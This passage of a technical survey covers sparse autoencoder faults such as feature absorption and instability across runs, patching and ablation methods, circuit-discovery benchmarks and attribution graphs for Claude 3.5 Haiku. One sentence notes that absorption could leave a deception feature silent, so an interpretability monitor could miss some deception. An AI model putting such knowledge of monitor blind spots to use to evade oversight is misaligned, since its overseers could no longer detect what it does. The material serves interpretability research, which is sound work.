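If the scores for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 are both above the threshold, the score for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4 must be too, although neither sum is 5. So no feature can recognise "the sum is 5" in one step. The model needs an intermediate step, which features like "6 + 9" provide. Mislabelling these features makes the intermediate step look like the result.

Ameisen and colleagues generally found human labels more reliable than automated ones. They point out that labeling mistakes must be far more common among features for refusing requests, because there may be dozens of slightly different refusal features and no complete list of problems to check them against.

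### Dead, split and absorbed features

The feature that a label describes may itself be faulty. The simplest fault is a dead feature, one that stops being active during training. Dead features waste computation but don't mislead anyone. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead if it has not been active for 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the features in their SAEs died, and they note that only 12 million of the 34 million features in another group's earlier SAE were alive. They reduced the problem by giving the encoder and decoder matching weights at the start and by adding a training term that makes dead features reconstruct whatever the live ones have missed. In their largest SAE, with 16 million features for GPT-4, only 7% were dead.

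Feature splitting is harder to judge. A small SAE may have one feature for words that start with L, while a larger one has separate features for the capital and the lower-case letter. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found such a pair in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. Both features are easy to understand, and for some purposes the finer division is better. Splitting becomes a problem when researchers want the general concept and no feature represents it. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", but found no feature that was active on all twelve. Features also became less general as the dictionary grew, so a bigger dictionary would not have helped. The researchers instead grouped related features by hand, which is slow and makes prompts harder to compare.

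Absorption is more misleading, because the general feature exists but misses some cases. In another of the Gemma SAEs, one feature seems to stand for "starts with S". It detects such words with an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. But it is inactive on the word "short", where a feature specific to "short" is active instead. The direction of this specific feature contains a small component of "starts with S". The feature was about five times as strong on "short" as the general feature usually is when active, which made up for the small size of the component. When Chanin and colleagues ablated the "short" feature, the model got much worse at naming the first letter. When they removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction before ablating the feature, the ablation had hardly any effect.

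This happens because of the sparsity penalty. If the two properties have directions at right angles and a strength of 1 each, using two active features adds a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature that points between the two directions, with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, reconstructs the activation just as well but adds only about $1.41\lambda$. Since "short" always starts with S, the SAE can merge the two properties into one feature every time the word appears.

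Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy example with four known features. A general feature was present in 25% of inputs, and a specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. The SAE's version of the general feature switched off whenever the specific one was present, so it missed a fifth of the inputs that contained the general feature. When the four features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them perfectly.

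To measure absorption in real SAEs, they trained a probe for each letter and counted the words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the SAE's features for that letter. They then used ablation to check whether another feature was carrying the letter information. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. This is a serious weakness for monitoring, because a deception feature could be inactive either because the model isn't deceiving anyone or because a more specific feature has absorbed that particular kind of deception.

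### Different features from different runs

SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features, which suggests that they don't simply discover the ones the model really uses. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. With about 131,000 features on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. TopK SAEs varied more than those trained with the older sparsity penalty, even when equally sparse. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features "truly used" by the model.

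*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) suggests that the problem is smaller than the 30% figure implies. The study compared runs across several models, layers, dictionary sizes and SAE types. The recurring features accounted for most of the SAEs' success in reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions. The others each had little effect and responded mostly to rare details of spelling or wording.

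Different runs still placed these features in the same regions of the activation space, so they were not random noise, but each run divided the regions differently. For example, one run may describe a plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another with (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each direction is 45 degrees from its nearest counterpart, so no two features match, but both pairs span the same plane. In such a case, it makes little sense to ask which individual features are the true ones. A claim about the whole plane would hold in both runs, but a claim about one direction might not. Claims about neurons don't have this problem, since everyone who studies a given model has the same neurons.

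### Tests with a known answer

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against, but researchers can make such a list for artificial data. Korznikov and colleagues generated vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. They made the test easier for the SAEs by giving them the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

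When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, which would normally count as reasonably good, but only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a close match in its dictionary. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. In a more realistic setting, where some features were far more common than others, all the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features. The other three types recovered 7–9%, and nearly all the features they found were among the most common.

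So a good reconstruction doesn't prove that the SAE has found the right features. The exact percentages probably apply less to language models, because the artificial features were independent and very crowded, with 32 per dimension. Curiously, TopK did best here, although Paulo and Belrose found it less consistent on real models.

### Tests on real models

For real models, most researchers rely on SAEBench, a collection of indirect tests. Its sparse probing test picks the few features that best indicate a concept, such as a profession or a language, and measures how well a classifier does with those features alone. Another test, RAVEL, edits facts by replacing feature activations for "Paris" with those from "Tokyo". It then checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. SAEBench also includes the automated label score and two tests that remove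 features and measure the effect on probes. In one, the probe has been trained on biased data in which, say, all the doctors are men, and removing the gender features should make it less biased.

Chanin (2026) audited these tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, running each one five times on the same SAE, tracking its scores during training, and trying some of the tests on artificial data with known features. Both tests that remove features did badly. With 500 features removed, their scores fell during training, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. On the artificial data, the test for biased probes ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

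The most reliable metric was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5, but even it separated similar SAEs poorly. Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each and could confidently distinguish the differences between them from chance on only 7 of 34 scores, four of which measured reconstruction. Many published improvements to SAEs rest on small differences in such scores, often from a single training run, and some of these improvements may be due to chance.

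Korznikov and colleagues tested how much of an SAE's good score comes from learning. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with one part frozen at random values. In some, they froze the features' directions. In others, they froze the encoder weights, so chance largely determined which texts activated each feature. The table compares these SAEs with fully trained ones.

| Test | Fully trained | Random directions | Random encoder |
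|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Probing with one feature (BatchTopK) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing facts (BatchTopK) | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The probing result is the most damaging because, among tens of thousands of random directions, some will match almost any concept by chance. A good probing score is therefore weak evidence of what the SAE has learned. Reconstruction and editing did get worse when part of the SAE was random.

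The paper's more striking claim, that its baselines match trained SAEs on nearly everything, relies mainly on a milder restriction. These SAEs could change their directions during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the random starting points. They scored 0.88 for labels, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, and did as well or better at editing facts. But it is an exaggeration to call these features random, because a unit vector with a component of 0.8 along its starting direction can still have a component of 0.6 along any perpendicular direction, which leaves a lot of room for learning. The result is good evidence that the tests can't distinguish precise features from rough ones, and weaker evidence that SAEs learn nothing.

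### Comparisons with simpler methods

Another way to judge SAEs is to compare them on a practical task with methods that don't need a dictionary. Several such comparisons appeared in 2025, and Chanin summarizes three. In one, classifiers built on SAE features did worse than ordinary logistic regression on the model's activations, even when training examples were scarce, some labels were wrong, or the test data differed from the training data, which are conditions where a dictionary of meaningful features might have been expected to help.

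The AxBench benchmark compared methods for steering a model towards a concept and for detecting it. Steering with SAE features worked less well than asking for the concept in the prompt. SAE features also did worse than a simple direction, the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team then reported similarly disappointing results on a safety-related probing task and gave SAE research a lower priority.

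Defenders of SAEs reply that these tasks all start from a known concept, which favours probes because they are trained on labelled examples. Anyone who can collect examples of harmful requests, for instance, can train a probe to detect them. An SAE needs no labels, so it can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. Barez and colleagues largely agree, and recommend probes and other supervised methods for known concepts and SAEs for open-ended discovery.

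The reply is reasonable, and it makes some of the faults above less important. A researcher can still discover a concept through a feature that misses a fifth of its cases, then collect examples and train a better detector. The "6 + 9" feature is a good example, since few people would have thought to train a probe for it. But to test the reply, researchers would have to count how many discoveries hold up when checked by other means, and compare that with what they would find by reading neurons or clustering texts. SAEBench does not measure this, and high label scores can't settle it, given how well the restricted SAEs did.

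### The position in 2026

The case against SAEs has become stronger since 2024, when the main worries were dead features and the compute needed for training. Research has since shown that a dictionary can give good reconstructions and plausible labels while missing most of the true features, at least on artificial data. Arora and colleagues found that circuits of neurons can be as small as circuits of SAE features, which removes another argument for SAEs. However, Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features were clearly easier to interpret than neurons by their automated measures, even after setting weak neuron activations to zero. Those measures also rely on language models' judgements of example texts, so they don't settle the matter.

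Research on dictionaries has continued. Even after its negative results, Google DeepMind published a second large set of SAEs, for its Gemma 3 models. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising the tests rather than the SAEs, and suggest that any new type of SAE should have to beat their restricted versions by a wide margin.

Barez and colleagues recommend that anyone using a dictionary to explain a decision ablate a feature to see whether the concept disappears from the model's answers, activate it to see whether the concept appears, and check that nothing unrelated changes. They also advise reporting how stable the features are across training runs. Few published comparisons of SAE types have properly accounted for this stability.

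## How can one tell which parts of a network caused an output?

Researchers test neurons, attention heads and the connections between them the same way they test features, and most claims about circuits rely on such tests. The result depends on what replaces the original activation and how the rest of the model responds to the change.

### Changing one activation

The usual example is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a language model should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect-object identification because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". To find the parts of the network responsible, a researcher needs a second, corrupted prompt that differs from the clean one only in the relevant respect. For example, replacing "John gave" with "Mary gave" changes the right answer to "John".

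The researcher also needs a way to measure the answer, most commonly the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A difference of 3 means that the model gives "Mary" about 20 times the probability of "John". The subtraction cancels anything that raises both logits equally, such as evidence that the next word is a name.

The experiment then takes three runs, which Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, call the clean, corrupt and patch runs:

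1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store every activation. Suppose the logit difference is 3.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt. Suppose the logit difference is −3.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation, such as the output of one attention head, with the stored clean one. Everything after that point recomputes as usual. Suppose the logit difference is now 1.

The head has restored

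$$\frac{1 - (-3)}{3 - (-3)} = \frac{4}{6} \approx 67\%$$

of the behaviour. If the patch had moved the difference only to −1, the model would still have answered "John", but the measure would have registered a partial effect of 33%.

One can also patch in the other direction, by copying a corrupted activation into the clean run. Restoring a part tests whether it is sufficient to bring the answer back, and corrupting it tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can disagree completely. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, restoring one brings the answer back fully, but corrupting one changes nothing. If the answer requires both heads, restoring one changes nothing, but corrupting one removes the answer.

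The choice of corrupted prompt also limits what the experiment can find. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of corrupted prompt in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads. When the corrupted prompt contained three different names, a head that helps to detect the repeated name ranked second. The same head fell out of the top 26 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names instead, because that prompt also contained a repeated name.

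### Zero, mean and resample ablation

An ablation removes a part's contribution and doesn't require a matched prompt. Suppose a head's activation is a single number that is 11 when the answer is "Mary", 9 when it is "John", and 10 on average. The table shows what each method does to this activation on a "Mary" sentence.

| Method | New activation | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | −11 |
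| Mean ablation | 10 | −1 |
| Resample ablation, from a random sentence | 11 or 9 | 0 or −2 |
| Patching, from the corrupted prompt | 9 | −2 |

Zero ablation makes by far the largest change, but nearly all of it comes from removing the constant 10, which carries no information about the names. Later parts of the model may depend on that constant, so removing it can make a head look important for the task when it isn't. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that zero ablation gave noisy results and used mean ablation instead.

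Mean ablation removes whatever varies across a set of reference sentences and keeps whatever they share. If every reference sentence repeats a name, the average still encodes that repetition. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names. The average may still be a value the part never takes on any real input, as with the 10 in the table.

Resample ablation uses only values that the part actually takes. But it has to average over many random sentences, and it removes everything that differs between them, including their topic. Patching from a matched prompt isolates one difference, but it can't detect a part that does the same thing on both prompts. None of these methods shows what a part computes.

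### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues used these tools to explain how GPT-2 small picks the right name. On their sentences the model has an average logit difference of 3.56 and prefers the right name 99.3% of the time. They worked backwards from the output with path patching, which changes a head's output only along chosen routes. This let them separate heads that affect the logits directly from heads that act through other heads. The resulting circuit has 26 heads, and its main steps are:

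1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads put most of their attention on the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads, which detect repeated patterns, provide the same information by another route.
2. At the final token, S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) pick up this signal and reduce the attention that later heads pay to "John".
3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

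The researchers tested these roles separately because attention patterns alone would not have been good evidence for them. When they passed many names through the name movers' weights, the same name was among the top five output words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also patched the heads of the first step. Changing the position of the repeated name had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads themselves, while changing the names but not their positions had less than 8%. These heads therefore mostly signal where the repeated name first appeared. Two other heads lower the score of the name they attend to, which works against the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that these negative name movers make the model less confident, which would reduce its loss when it is wrong.

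They then applied three tests to the circuit. To test faithfulness, they ablated everything outside it and got a logit difference of 3.10, or 87% of the original. To test minimality, they checked that every head in the circuit made a difference of at least 1% in some situation. To test completeness, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results. The results were similar when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads, but a targeted search found sets for which the results differed by up to 3.09, nearly the whole original logit difference, so the circuit is clearly missing something. The faithfulness test alone could not have revealed this problem, because a simpler circuit, without the negative name movers and some of the other heads, came even closer to the full model on that test, within 0.1.

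The circuit led to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of cases in which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%, while the share was 0.4% with an extra mention of John. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit. They also left the MLP blocks intact throughout, although the model can't do the task if all of them after the first are ablated.

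### Automated search

Finding such a circuit by hand is slow. Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, automates the patching. It treats the model as a graph, with attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes and an edge wherever one component reads what another has added to the residual stream. Makou and colleagues describe ACDC as repeatedly removing the edges whose patching has the smallest effect and keeping the rest as the circuit. The result is sensitive to how the effect is measured and to the threshold for calling it small.

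The method also requires a lot of computation, because each edge needs its own run. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, counting each attention head's three inputs separately (two determine where the head attends, and one determines what information it moves).

Attribution patching estimates all these effects from gradients. If $m$ is the logit difference and $a$ is an activation,

$$m(\text{patched}) - m(\text{clean}) \approx (a_{\text{corrupted}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{\text{clean}}$$

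Two forward passes, one on each prompt, give every activation, and one backward pass from $m$ gives every gradient. These three passes are enough to score all the parts, however many there are.

The formula assumes that the rest of the network is linear, so its estimate can be wrong. Suppose that the logit difference rises one for one with a head's activation until the activation reaches 1, and then stays level. If the clean activation is 4 and the corrupted one is 0, patching in the corrupted activation lowers the logit difference by 1. But the curve is flat at 4, so the gradient and the estimate are both zero.

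The integrated-gradients version averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. With five steps, the points are 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4. Only the first lies on the slope, so the average gradient is 0.2 and the estimate is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, close to the true 1. The method is called EAP-IG when applied to edges. One variant blends the word vectors of the two prompts and needs a few passes per step. Another blends the activations layer by layer, which multiplies the computation by the number of layers. Both variants score each edge separately, so they can miss edges that matter only in combination.

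Learned edge masks consider many edges at once. Each edge gets a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which mixes its normal value with the corrupted one:

$$a' = \alpha\, a + (1 - \alpha)\, a_{\text{corrupted}}$$

Training adjusts all these numbers together to preserve the model's answers, while a penalty pushes as many of them as possible towards zero. The edges that keep high values form the circuit. This approach requires careful tuning, and usually a new training run for each circuit size. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) avoids both the penalty and the repeated runs. At each training step, its method, MAttr, picks a random number $k$ and makes the mask values add up to $k$. One run then ranks all the parts, and researchers can use the ranking to take a circuit of any size.

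All these methods normally give global explanations, whereas an attribution graph describes the steps behind a single answer.

### When other parts compensate

Wang and colleagues ablated all three known name movers at once to check that they had not missed any. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, now had a large direct effect on the output.

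Gong, Lu and colleagues measured this compensation in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026). When they removed the three name movers, the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also held the backups at their original outputs, so that the backups couldn't compensate, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Transformers rescale the residual stream, which amplifies what is left when something is missing, and this could account for part of the compensation. With the rescaling held fixed, the backups still kept about 80% of their growth in importance.

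When backups can take over for an ablated part, a small effect from the ablation shows that the model can do without the part, but not that the part was idle in the original run. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a standard puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Her throw was the cause, even though Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if she hadn't thrown. When the researchers patched the name movers and the backups as groups, the backups looked more important (0.74 against 0.14). When they also held later components at their original values, the name movers looked more important (1.16 against 0.60).

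*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* expresses the disagreement between the two directions of patching as a sum:

$$\text{effect of corrupting} = \text{effect of restoring} + \text{interaction}$$

The interaction measures how much a part's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. For the name mover 9.9 (head 9 in layer 9), the sum is 0.294 = 2.575 − 2.281. This head ranks first in the model by the effect of restoring and twelfth by the effect of corrupting. But restoring can also underrate heads. Restoring the heads that detect the repeated name has almost no effect, because their signal is useless unless other heads are working normally.

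Interactions between heads can make a larger ablation have a smaller effect. In the same study, ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit helped the model while the circuit was intact, but pushed it towards the wrong name once the circuit was ablated.

Backups are a problem for automated search. A completely dormant backup has no effect in the intact model, and Gong and colleagues prove that scores based on a part's activation, gradient and single ablation in that model can fail to distinguish it from an irrelevant part. They instead ablate each head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers removed, and look for heads whose effect has grown. This method identified the eight known backups with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, while the best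 gradient method applied to the intact model scored 0.67. However, it only works if the researcher already knows the main heads. The evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. Growth in effect correlated with measured compensation in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

Even the label "backup" may be too simple. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports that three of the four backups that most resemble name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. They may have been contributing all along. (Wang and colleagues selected the backups by their direct effect on the output, which is a different measure, so the two results don't strictly conflict.)

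### How the methods rank

For a while, researchers compared search methods by how well they recovered circuits that people had found by hand. The rankings varied by task. For example, the learned method in *IBCircuit* (2026) did best on the indirect-object circuit but worse than ACDC on Greater-Than, another well-studied task. Circuits found by hand are also an imperfect standard, given the indirect-object circuit's results on the completeness test.

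The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) evaluates circuit-finding methods without needing a known circuit. It uses the indirect-object task, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in four models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. For each method, it builds circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and measures faithfulness at each size, where 1 means the circuit gives the same logit difference as the full model. One score is the average distance from 1 across sizes, so lower is better. The table gives this score for three cases in which all the listed methods ran.

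| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

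EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average across the benchmark. Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen, given that the gradient methods only approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it did badly because it is so slow that they used fewer examples, and because it tests each edge by itself. They also tried the methods on a small model they had trained to contain a known circuit. On that model, exact patching was worse than random at picking out the right edges (0.28 against 0.44, where 1 is perfect), and EAP-IG with blended activations was best at 0.81.

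The benchmark's other score is the average faithfulness itself, which can exceed 1. For example, a circuit that leaves out the negative name movers may favour the right name more strongly than the full model does. This score is useful for finding the parts that help with a task, but it can give higher scores to circuits that behave differently from the model.

Later entries improved on both scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition based on the benchmark. One team averaged the results of several gradient methods and a learned mask, which raised average faithfulness on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small from 1.85 with EAP-IG to 2.43. Another team discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. Its circuits were usually very close to the full model, but on multiple-choice questions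 in Llama the distance was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG.

In 2026 MAttr took first place on the public leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, ahead of 1.95 in second place. Circuits that matched the full model at every size would score 1, so a score of 5.6 must come largely from circuits that exaggerate the model's preference. *Slaying the Hydra* confirms this on the benchmark's public test data, where MAttr's average distance from 1 was about 0.92, against 0.24 for the method the paper introduces. MAttr's lead is still partly real, since its circuits also recovered the model's behaviour at smaller sizes than the other method's did.

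*Slaying the Hydra* also tested circuits of attention heads on 15 combinations of model and task. Besides faithfulness, it measured how much of the behaviour disappears when the circuit is removed, and subtracted the damage to other tasks. The subtraction matters because removing a head that the model needs for every task will also disrupt the one being studied. The table gives average scores, which favour small circuits and have a maximum of 1.

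| Method | Faithfulness | Effect of removal | Effect minus damage to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's own method, standard settings | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching of each head | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Attribution patching | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| MAttr | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

Here exact patching did about as well as the new method, and EAP-IG did worse than the plain gradient formula it had beaten on MIB. The two rankings differ in several ways, including the use of heads instead of edges, so neither is enough to show which method is best in general. But researchers often have little reason to use a shortcut for attention heads. Patching all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B took 97 minutes on the slowest task, compared with about 15 for the new method, and on the smaller models exact patching was faster. At the same rate, patching each of Llama's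 MLP neurons would take about a month, so researchers still rely on gradients or learned masks for neurons and extracted features.

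## How is one decision traced step by step?

Circuit searches identify the parts of a network that matter for a whole task, but not the steps behind a particular answer. In March 2025 Ameisen and colleagues published a method that traces those steps for a single prompt. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others and by how much. They developed it mostly on a small research model with 18 layers, and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

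One prompt is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the small model completes with "DAG". The group is fictional, so the model can't have memorised its acronym and has to find the initials of the last three words and put them in order.

### Replacing the MLP blocks

The method starts with a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates all of a model's MLP blocks using sparse features. A feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of the MLP block in that layer and every later one:

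$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the imitation of the block's real output $y^{\ell}$. Training minimises

$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell, i} \tanh\!\left(c\, \lVert d_i^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

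where $d_i^{\ell}$ joins all the output vectors of feature $i$ in layer $\ell$ into one list, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a very strong feature costs little more than a moderately strong one. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million, with 235 active.

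Ameisen and colleagues let features write to many layers because models often repeat the same information across consecutive layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version replaced them all with features in layer 1. This makes the graph much easier to follow, but it may leave out steps the model takes.

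Replacing the output of every MLP block with the transcoder's output gives a replacement model, in which attention still works as usual. The researchers tested it on tokens that the 18-layer model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest ones. The best replacement model matched the original's top prediction on 50% of them. Small errors in early layers change the input to later layers and can grow there.

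### A version for one prompt

A model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a specific answer. The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They correct each block's output at each token by adding an error term equal to the difference between the real output and the transcoder's. They also freeze the attention patterns and the divisors used in the rescaling steps at their values from the original run.

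The resulting model has exactly the same activations and outputs as the original model. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, this holds only for the given input, because the errors differ from prompt to prompt. The match is also not evidence that the transcoder is good, since a transcoder that always produced zero would match too, with the error terms supplying its entire missing output.

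Freezing makes it possible to add up influences exactly, since the only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold. The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely next tokens. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell = \ell_s}^{\ell_t - 1} d_s^{\ell} \cdot J^{\ell} e_t$$

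where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is called the virtual weight. The vector $d_s^{\ell}$ is what the source adds at layer $\ell$ for each unit of activation, and $e_t$ is the direction along which the target measures the residual stream. The matrix $J^{\ell}$ describes how the frozen attention heads and the residual stream carry a vector from the source's position to the target's.

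A small example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose that the residual stream has only two numbers, and that a "say Austin" feature at the last token has $e_t = (1, 2)$ and a threshold of 1. It has three inputs:

- A "Texas" feature on the token "Dallas" has an activation of 3 and writes (1, 0). An attention head copies this to the last token with an attention weight of 0.5. The virtual weight is 0.5 × (1 × 1 + 0 × 2) = 0.5.
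- A "say a capital" feature on the last token has an activation of 2. It writes (0.1, 0.1) in one layer and (0.1, 0.3) in the next, which add up to (0.2, 0.4). The virtual weight is 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.
- An error term on the last token is (−0.1, 0.3), which contributes −0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.5.

| Source | Activation | Virtual weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| "say a capital" | 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
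| Error term | – | – | 0.5 |

The edges add up to 4, which is above the threshold, so "say Austin" has an activation of 4. An eighth of that comes from the error term, which has no incoming edges and no interpretation. The calculation uses the attention weight of 0.5 as a fixed input, so the graph doesn't show why the head attended to "Dallas".

### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To find the important ones, the researchers ignore the signs of the edges and rescale them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. In the example, the shares are 0.375 for "Texas", 0.5 for "say a capital" and 0.125 for the error. Suppose that the logit for "Austin" gets 80% of its input from "say Austin" and 20% directly from "Texas". The total influence of "Texas" on the answer is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5, while that of the error term is 0.8 × 0.125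 = 0.1. For a whole graph, with the shares in a matrix $A$, the same sum over paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

A person then sorts the remaining features into groups called supernodes. In the acronym example, three features respond to "digital" in different contexts or with different capitalisation. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, and all three features influence the same later nodes, so they form one group. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering methods, but none could produce all the groups they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes another clustering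 technique to reduce this manual work.

The acronym graph has three main paths, one for each word whose initial is still needed. For example, "Digital" promotes a group of features that puts D in the first position, and "Analytics" promotes one that puts A in the second. These feed into "say DA\_" and then "say DAG". The word "National" has little influence in the graph, even though the model has to detect that the N is already there. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects where the attention heads attend.

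### Testing a graph

The graph describes the local replacement model, so its steps are hypotheses about the original model. To test them, the researchers change a group's activations in the original model and measure the effect on later groups and the answer. For the acronym, they reversed the sign of each group's activations in turn. Suppressing the features for a word suppressed the features for its first letter, and "say DA\_" became weaker when they suppressed either "Digital" or "Analytics". Multiplying the activations of the group that puts A in the second position by −1 had little effect on the answer, but multiplying them by −5 changed it. That group contains only one feature, and features outside it may contribute to the same effect.

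Some of this agreement is automatic. The researchers calculate how the change affects the MLP outputs over a range of layers, hold those outputs fixed, and let the model compute the rest. With attention frozen too, a feature that reads the residual stream at the end of this range must respond as the graph predicts, since its input is the same sum as before. Effects in later layers are the informative ones. If the graph shows A promoting B and B promoting C, suppressing A will weaken B almost by definition, but C and the final answer may not change as predicted. The researchers also usually reported the range of layers that gave the largest effect, which favours their hypotheses. Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's output as the best evidence, and they fixed their labels and groups before measuring any of these changes.

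### Three cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The Dallas graph passes this test well. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", while suppressing "capital" did the reverse. When "say a capital" was suppressed, the model no longer completed the sentence with a capital. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features, taken from a trace of the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", made the model answer "Sacramento". Swaps also worked with places that are not American states, but some required stronger activations, so those features may fit the circuit less naturally.

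In the rhyming case, the model completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for the sound of "it" promoted features for "rabbit" and "habit", which were already active at the line break, before the second line began. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word. The "rabbit" features also helped produce "like" in the middle of the line, through features for comparisons.

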